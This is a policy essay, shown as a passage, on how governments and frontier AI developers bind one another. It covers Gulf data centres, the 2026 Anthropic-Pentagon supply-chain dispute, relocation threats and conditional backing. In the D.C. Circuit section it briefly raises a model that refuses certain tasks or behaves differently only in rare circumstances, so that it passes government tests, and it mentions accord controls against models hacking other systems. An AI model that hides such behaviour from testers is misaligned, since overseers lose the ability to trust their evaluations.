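The United States and the United Arab Emirates made a more physical commitment in May 2025, when they announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies will operate data centres there. In return for access to American chips, the Emirates promised to prevent the chips from being diverted and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.

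Both governments describe this as a mutually beneficial bargain. The Emirates wants an economy that depends less on oil. David Sacks argued that if the United States refused to supply the Gulf, China's Huawei would. American critics replied that the chips or the work done on them might still reach China, and that the United States was exporting a resource it needed at home. Sacks and the critics were both arguing about the American national interest, and neither side assumed that Washington was doing OpenAI a favour.

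The agreement covers chips and investment and does not oblige the United States to defend the Emirates. But American forces had been at Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi long before the campus existed. In January 2022, when the Houthi movement in Yemen fired missiles at Abu Dhabi, American troops at the base helped intercept them. The United States would therefore have been involved in the Emirates' defence even without AI data centres there.

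The first attacks on data centres in the region resulted from a war that the American government had chosen to fight, not one that the data centres had drawn it into. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain.

OpenAI may still have been bolder because of American protection. Sam Altman's idea of a data centre built like an embassy or a military base suggests that he had considered such protection, and a developer might hesitate to put valuable chips within range of Iranian missiles if no American forces were nearby. Cheap energy and a partner willing to pay for construction could also explain the decision to build there. But OpenAI could not have acted alone, because the project needed American export licences, and the government accepted the exposure knowingly. If the government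 later has to protect the campus at great cost, it will be entangled in Kim's sense but not entrapped.

That exposure could grow. Suppose each gigawatt of computing power in Abu Dhabi is worth 3 units to the United States, which would defend the site in a crisis only if more than 10 units were at stake. It would give up a site with one gigawatt but defend the same site once it had five, worth 15 units. The government would then be acting in its own interest, though the earlier construction would have created that interest. This would be entrapment only if developers had built up the dependence beyond what officials had agreed to. Officials can prevent that as long as they decide on each large shipment of chips separately and keep track of the total.

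### Companies drawn into governments' disputes

In several of these cases, a government's dispute harmed companies that had not started it. Alliance theory allows for this too. Peh and colleagues argue that weaker partners can also fear entrapment, because they have little control over a stronger ally and fewer ways to escape the consequences. Japan feared this in the late 1950s, when American bases on its soil could have drawn it into a war with China or the Soviet Union. The Gulf states and the companies with data centres there are now in a similar position.

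The French developer Mistral is an even clearer example. After the EU fined X, Greer's office named Mistral among the European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral had no part in the EU's decision. France's state investment bank owns shares in Mistral, so American restrictions on the company would also cost the French public money and give Paris another reason to retaliate. Chatham House, a London research institute, expects more friction of this kind as Washington and Beijing try to protect their AI champions' market positions.

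Peh and colleagues find that when South Korea feared an American war with North Korea, it stayed loyal to the alliance while talking to the North and seeking a peaceful solution. American developers have behaved somewhat similarly in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's AI code while their government was attacking the EU's digital rules, which reduced the chance of a dispute that might have lost them European customers. A developer with a large foreign market therefore has reason to avoid disputes even when its patron is eager for them.

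## Abandonment: governments that drop developers and developers that leave

A developer may fear abandonment if its government stays out of its disputes, and may accept terms it thinks unsafe to keep the government's support. Governments also fear losing developers, and may relax a rule to keep one or make it harder for it to leave.

Both fears played a part in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government dropped a developer it relied on, and one of its reasons was that the developer might stop supplying it during a war.

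### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, from March 2025. In July Anthropic received one of the Pentagon's four awards to frontier developers.

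By January 2026, the military's usage policy for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

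In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

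The Pentagon held that elected officials and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael later said that Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer facing an attack would have good reason to reject that arrangement. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

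Anthropic had some bargaining power. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, where the contractor Palantir had integrated it. But this dependence also worried officials, who said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied raising concerns about the raid, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

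### The orders of February and March 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

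Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

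Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March. They rest on two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military technology purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
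| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result in 2026 | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September by two votes to one |

Hegseth's public ban went much further than the first statute, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company only from certain sensitive systems. The Justice Department later described a narrower penalty to the California court, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The department said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon told them otherwise.

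The broader version had already led more than a hundred companies to contact Anthropic with worries about doing business with it, and one partner to switch to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon award. A government can therefore cost a developer far more than it gave if it also frightens the developer's private customers.

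### The finding of retaliation in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the orders and the first designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war.

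In her final ruling of 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair hearing. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon was still free to buy AI from other companies.

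The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, but Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and both Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology. Nor did the government act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, another Anthropic model.

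The government replied that it would have reached the same judgement if Anthropic had refused in private. It said Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered no penalty until it rejected the contract term. The timing lends this argument some support, because Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on that term. Lin answered that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it is a much weaker explanation for a ban on all business with military contractors, which looks more like punishment.

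Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Lin's ruling left the second designation in place. In early September, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

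### The appeal ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

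Katsas also responded to the evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model, arguing that the Pentagon will need newer versions and that Anthropic shapes their behaviour through training. Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether testing would reveal a tendency to refuse certain tasks. Ordinary refusals would be easy to find, but a model that behaved differently only in rare circumstances could pass the tests.

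Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not include a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

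The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The appeal judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but they disagreed with her about the Pentagon's motive. They found that it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in November.

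A victory in its Pentagon case might come too late to restore Anthropic's position. In September the Pentagon's technology chief said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### The rivals' terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

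However, OpenAI also accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", and its contract forbids autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause might forbid less. OpenAI says later changes would not weaken the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this reading for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but its broader reference to Pentagon policy has no date.

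OpenAI relies more on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, under safety systems it operates, and some of its engineers and researchers have clearance to supervise their use. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. That argument does not cover how much a cloud model could help people choose targets. Still, these controls give OpenAI a way to detect misuse that Anthropic never had with Claude Gov.

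On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Altman later admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement. Amodei had already dismissed the agreement's protections as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. Neither company is an impartial judge of the terms, because Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI and OpenAI had an interest in making its terms look strict.

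The other developers had been more accommodating from the start. Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their usual safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

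Anthropic's rivals profited from its exclusion, but some also feared the precedent. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer all developers the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon was also protecting itself against abandonment. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the new agreements included open-source models that no supplier could withdraw. Constantin reports that in June a presidential memorandum required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. Governments cannot normally impose such a rule on an ally. The rule protects soldiers from a sudden loss of software but could also delay a developer that wanted to withdraw a model after discovering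 a dangerous fault.

### The June 2026 ban on foreign access

In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls cut off all foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reason was the models' safeguards, not the Pentagon contract, but the order showed again how quickly the US government could close part of a developer's market.

British users lost access along with everyone else abroad. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend of 13 and 14 June asking the White House for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, so the loss was temporary.

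A country that relies on a foreign developer also relies on that developer's government, as Britain's experience shows. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies and had done nothing to provoke the ban, but Anthropic could not have protected its British customers without breaking American law.

Governments in this position have good reason to support their own developers. Constantin writes that European laboratories had drawn conclusions from the episode and that Mistral was building defence models. A wider choice of suppliers would make each country less vulnerable to Washington. It would also mean more national champions and more governments reluctant to let their own developer fall behind.

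### Unreliable backing and moral hazard

Backing that the state can suddenly withdraw is poor insurance. The developer in the earlier example switches from careful to fast work once the state covers more than 20% of its accident losses. If the developer were certain the state would keep its promise, a promise to cover half of those losses would be enough to make it switch. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the state will keep the promise, the expected cover is 0.30 × 50% = 15%, and it still works carefully. It switches to fast work only if it thinks the chance is above 40%.

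Anthropic went from a Pentagon award to a government-wide ban in less than eight months. An executive who watched this should put less trust in any unwritten promise of rescue. However, the government dropped Anthropic for refusing a demand, not for causing an accident. A more compliant developer might conclude that officials would stand by it after an accident as long as it had given them what they wanted. The dispute may therefore have weakened moral hazard at independent-minded developers and strengthened it at compliant ones.

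Fear of abandonment can also make a developer take risks directly. Suppose the government asks to use a model in a way that raises the chance of an accident by five percentage points. If an accident costs the developer 250, accepting the request costs it 12.5 on average. The developer will refuse if it would lose only government business worth 10. If the government also threatens its private customers, so that refusing could cost it 40, it will accept if it thinks the government is more than about 31% likely to carry out the threat.

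Government business adds to a developer's franchise value, but it encourages care only if the developer would lose that business after an accident. A developer that expects to lose its contracts for refusing a government request has a reason to keep quiet about its doubts.

Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions but accepted enormous losses to keep the last two. It also weakened its general pledge to pause development on the day of the meeting with Hegseth, though probably for other reasons. OpenAI said it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. It signed an agreement within hours of Anthropic's expulsion and had to amend it three days later. The agreement looks hurried, although OpenAI says it had been preparing for classified work, and the haste concerned a contract rather than the testing of a model. Neither company's conduct is clear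 evidence that fear of the government made its models less safe.

Refusing also harmed Anthropic less than first seemed likely, because the company had enough private business to survive without government backing. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

### What a developer can take abroad

A developer might respond to a hostile government by moving to a friendlier country. Some of its assets are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit on a portable drive. Researchers can move if they get visas and their families agree. The company can list its shares or set up a new headquarters abroad.

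The law complicates even these moves. Sending a model's parameters abroad can count as an export, and the order of June 2026 suggests that the US government would be willing to block it. American tax law also discourages companies from moving only on paper. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of a new foreign parent, the United States generally still taxes it as an American company, unless it has substantial business in its new country.

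Computing power is much harder to move. A frontier developer needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and a new host would need years to build them and connect them to the grid. Even at the Abu Dhabi campus, the builders expected to open only the first 200 megawatts of the planned five gigawatts in 2026. American export rules also cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so a developer that left the United States might still need the US government's permission to train its next model.

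Opening an office abroad gives a developer access to local staff and customers, but its main computing power and legal home stay where they were, so the developer has not relocated.

A developer's threat to relocate is believable only if staying would cost it more than leaving. Suppose a new rule would cost a developer 5 a year for ten years, or 50 in total, while moving would cost it 80 in lost computing power and delayed models. Officials can safely ignore the threat. But if they also cancel the developer's contracts and scare away customers, costing it another 40 in total, staying would cost 90 and the developer would have a reason to leave. A developer is therefore more likely to leave if the government abandons it.

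### Manus and China's controls on exit

Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and dismissed most of its staff in China. It had become famous that March for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and website building with little supervision. An American venture capital firm had then led its next funding round. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

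Moving was much easier for Manus than it would be for a frontier developer. It had only about a hundred employees and built its agent on other companies' models, including Claude, so it did not need huge data centres for training. It also had a strong reason to move, because American investors and AI suppliers were becoming wary of Chinese companies.

Beijing still had power over Manus after the move. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China while they reviewed the sale. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it.

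Such an order is hard to carry out once a buyer has taken over the staff and seen the code, but it can still deter other companies from trying a similar deal. Investors now know that a Singapore address may not make a Chinese start-up safe to buy, and founders know that officials can hold them if they return home.

China had been trying to keep its AI experts at home for some time. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company was holding their passports. China mainly restricts people, while the United States mainly restricts chips, models and corporate purchases. Both kinds of control make it harder for a developer to threaten to leave, so its government has less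 need to make concessions.

### Foreign offers to Anthropic

Several British officials saw an opportunity in Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited the company to expand there in March 2026. In April the Financial Times reported that the British government was preparing proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there. Later that month Anthropic announced a new London office with room for 800 people.

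These offers did not amount to relocation, because Britain was not offering to replace Anthropic's American data centres and probably could not have done so. Anthropic was threatening to leave a contract, not the country, when it fought the Pentagon in American courts and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Anthropic's presence in London also did little for Britain, which got no exemption from the June ban.

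The offers may still have helped Anthropic by showing that other governments wanted it. But they did not soften the US government's position. The Pentagon kept the designation, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls two months after the British proposals became public.

### Whether threats to leave have softened any rule

OpenAI made its best-known threat to leave in May 2023, when Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The threat was to withdraw from a market rather than to move OpenAI's headquarters, which would not have exempted it from the Act because the Act applies to any developer that sells its models in the EU.

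The threat does not seem to have worked. OpenAI had some success with ordinary lobbying before Altman's remark. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and that the text the European Parliament approved did not do so. But the final Act of 2024 imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models that were not in the original 2021 proposal. The strongest resistance to those duties in late 2023 came from France, Germany and Italy. France and Germany wanted to protect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and worried that these companies would fall behind, not that OpenAI would leave.

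OpenAI had also just shown that it wanted European customers enough to make concessions. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked access there, then restored it four weeks later after adding age checks and giving users more control over their data.

Developers can more credibly threaten to withhold one product than to leave. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Withholding a product costs a developer much less than leaving and can put pressure on officials whose own companies want the product. It is also compatible with safety, since withholding a risky model harms nobody.

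Developers can more plausibly threaten to leave an American state than to leave the country, because a company can move from California to Texas without changing its chips, customers or national government. In August 2024 OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, warned that California's safety bill SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, and a year later signed a lighter one, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

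This is the closest any threat to leave has come to softening a rule for frontier developers, but its influence is hard to separate from that of other objections. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of the danger of their uses, and prominent members of Congress from his own party had opposed it.

In 2025 OpenAI needed to resolve objections from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to its plan for a new corporate structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if the plan failed, which OpenAI denied. In October Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. When Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan, he announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in California.

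## Conditional backing: terms that could limit the danger

OpenAI committed to staying in California as the state's attorney general agreed not to oppose its new corporate structure. A government that gives a developer something it wants can make that backing conditional on the developer taking more care, and cut its support if the developer falls short.

Withdrawing support also hurts the government, so a developer may doubt that officials would do it. In the earlier example, a developer with half its accident losses covered works fast, because fast work is worth 42.5 to it and careful work only 38.75. Suppose the government threatens to withdraw that cover, which is worth 7.5 to a developer working fast, along with contracts worth 12.5. By working fast, the developer would risk 20 to gain 3.75, so it works carefully only if it sees more than an 18.75% chance of losing the support. If inspectors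 would notice fast work half the time, the developer must believe there is more than a 37.5% chance that officials would then act.

Cutting ties would save the government the 7.5 it expects to pay for accidents. If switching suppliers would cost it 10, overlooking the fast work is cheaper, and a developer that can work this out will ignore a threat to cut ties. The threat becomes believable if other suppliers are ready and switching costs only 4. The Pentagon's classified agreements with eight companies therefore give it more power over each of them. Threats of smaller penalties, such as delaying one payment, are also more believable because the penalties cost the government little.

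Anthropic's exclusion shows that officials will sometimes punish a developer they rely on, though not that they would do so for carelessness.

Useful terms should make a developer more careful, and they have to be believable in a crisis. They should also keep the government out of the developer's foreign disputes and avoid giving the developer a reason to leave. The table shows how well six proposals meet these standards.

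| Proposal | More care? | Less entrapment? | Reason to leave? | Believable in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law against rescues | With debt; uncertain for safety | No effect | Only if another state offers a guarantee | If the country could tolerate the failure |
| Equal support for all developers | Little, without safety terms | No | No | Yes, if only one developer fails |
| Safety terms in contracts and loans | If officials can check them | Little effect | Some, if other countries ask for less | If there are other suppliers |
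| Public shares with a veto | If officials use it for safety | No, probably more | Yes, though a veto could block a move | Fairly |
| Compulsory insurance from a developer-owned company | If the insurer can see the risk | Slightly | Little, if it covers all who sell in the country | Up to the insurer's limit |
| Public takeover of a failed developer | If owners and managers lose out | No, more | For well-paid staff | Yes |

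### Refusing a rescue

David Sacks's statement that there would be no bailout was not binding. Congress could go further and forbid agencies to lend to a single AI developer or guarantee its debts. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act similarly barred the Federal Reserve from designing emergency loans to save one company. But officials can still find exceptions. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators protected all its depositors, including those with deposits above the normal insurance limit. The bank's shareholders lost their investment, so other bankers still had some reason to be careful.

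A government's refusal to rescue a company is more credible if the company's failure would do less damage. The Dodd-Frank Act required the largest banks to plan how they could be wound down in an orderly way. A frontier AI developer could file a similar plan for keeping its models secure and available while a new owner took over, which would give officials less reason to rescue the developer.

Ruling out a rescue should discourage excessive borrowing, but its effect on safety is uncertain because fear of commercial failure can also make a developer rush. A sensible law would still let the government help the victims of an accident.

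Leicht's preference for helping the whole industry also makes a refusal to rescue a developer more believable, since officials can let one fail if its competitors are healthy. But a developer that gets support however it behaves has no new reason to be careful. And a government committed to every developer may end up defending any of them abroad.

### Terms in contracts and loans

A government can write safety conditions into a contract or loan and demand its money back if the developer breaks them. In the example, a developer with half its losses covered would work carefully if it had to repay more than 75 after an accident, because it would then stand to lose more than 200, including its own half of the loss. The clause works only if the developer still has that much after an accident. A government could avoid this problem by withholding part of the money until outside reviewers approve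 the developer's safeguards.

American industrial policy already uses repayment clauses. A chipmaker that receives a grant under the CHIPS Act of 2022 must repay the money if it significantly expands chipmaking in China within ten years. But governments can waive such terms. When the United States took its stake in Intel in August 2025, it gave up its repayment and profit-sharing rights over $2.2 billion in earlier grants. The government received shares as part of the wider deal, but it still relaxed the terms just when a struggling national champion needed money.

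Officials also have to choose terms they can check. They can easily measure how long a developer spends on testing, but the developer could spend that time on undemanding tests, much as the American banks approved for aid improved their official ratios while taking more risk. A government may also use its bargaining power for other purposes, as when the Pentagon sought contract terms with Anthropic that would put fewer limits on its models.

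Gan's model suggests a more unusual condition, which is that every developer publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. In the model, a common rule that achieves this pace lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and Gan notes that it would also help foreign rivals. A government worried about China is unlikely to ask for it.

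### Shares that carry control

A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights would not let the government stop a reckless decision. The US government owns about twice that share of Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The fund OpenAI proposed was meant to share out profits, which would not require control of the company.

A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, however little they have invested. The US government obtained one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. For example, US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or send production abroad. That September, after officials objected, the company reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois.

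A golden share in an AI developer could require the company to get the government's consent before training or releasing a model that had failed an agreed test. Officials could refuse without losing their supplier, so the veto would be more believable than a threat to cancel a contract. However, US officials used their golden share in US Steel to protect jobs. They might likewise put an AI developer's lead over China first, and approve a model that their own inspectors thought unsafe.

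Control would also increase the risk of entrapment, because foreign governments could blame Washington for harm done by a model it had the power to stop. A veto could keep the developer's headquarters in the country, but researchers could still leave and new founders could still start companies elsewhere.

### Insurance from a company the developers own

An insurer loses money when its customers are careless, so it has a reason to inspect them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes that the government require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the ordinary insurance market. A developer could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is too dependent on its parent to restrain it.

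Trout would prefer a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay a premium based on its risk and level of activity. Because developers would pay for one another's accidents, they would have a reason to support strict inspections and shared safety research. No single company would control the board. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout suggests that if developers refused to cooperate, the government could make cover compulsory and push commercial insurers into a joint pool to provide it. Premiums would probably be higher in the pool, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual.

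American nuclear power uses both arrangements. A pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers some risks, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers others. Trout reports that in the 1970s insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. For a fleet of 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 210 years. Trout also gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents, though federal inspectors and the operators' own institute were also working to reduce them.

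In the example, insurance helps if the premium depends on how carefully the developer works. A developer with only 150 to lose works fast, because it could not pay the full 250 cost of an accident. Suppose the law makes it buy full cover at a fair price, which is 2.5 for careful work and 15 for fast work. Careful work is then worth 37.5 and fast work 35, so the developer becomes careful. But if the insurer cannot tell careful work from fast work and charges the same premium for both, fast work is worth 10 more. Even a developer rich enough to pay for an accident would then work fast, because the insurer would bear the whole loss.

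The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI safety well enough to reduce the danger. Insurers can also find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Trout accepts this problem and recommends disclosure laws and liability without proof of fault, so that insurers would gain less by hiding evidence.

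On pricing, Trout argues that an insurer can test an AI model much more cheaply than a reactor, and that even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a developer's activity would discourage reckless growth. Such a premium seems likely to limit activity, but it would not reward a developer for better safeguards. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining it.

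A mutual with five or six members could not spread losses widely. Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for rare catastrophes and relies instead on the insurer's motive to prevent them. Five equal members would each owe $2 billion for a disaster as costly as NotPetya. A disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic would bankrupt the mutual, and the government would again have to decide whom to rescue. After smaller disasters, if the mutual paid foreign victims promptly, their governments would have less to demand from Washington.

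### Public takeover of a failed developer

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. The companies' researchers would work in national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional public utilities would run the data centres and sell computing power, much as they sell water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

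Schneier and Sanders's plan could make a refusal to rescue a developer more believable, because officials could keep the technology while letting the owners lose their money. The plan would give executives and investors no golden parachute and would bring salaries into line with the civil service. These terms should reduce moral hazard, provided officials kept to them. But if officials paid shareholders a generous price to avoid a court fight over compensation, the takeover would amount to a bailout.

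The pay cut would also drive employees away. Schneier and Sanders accept that dissatisfied employees could leave, and some might join a foreign government's developer. A reader of Schneier's site objected that other companies would buy the pieces anyway, so no takeover was needed. Another reader feared that the current administration would use a public laboratory for authoritarian control. Public ownership would also make the government responsible for the developer's accidents and foreign disputes.

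The proposal addresses commercial failure and gives no protection against a profitable developer that takes too many risks. Commercial failure also did not look imminent. Six weeks later, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### The White House Accord

The government has so far chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers of protection that the accord asks for:

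1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company responds.

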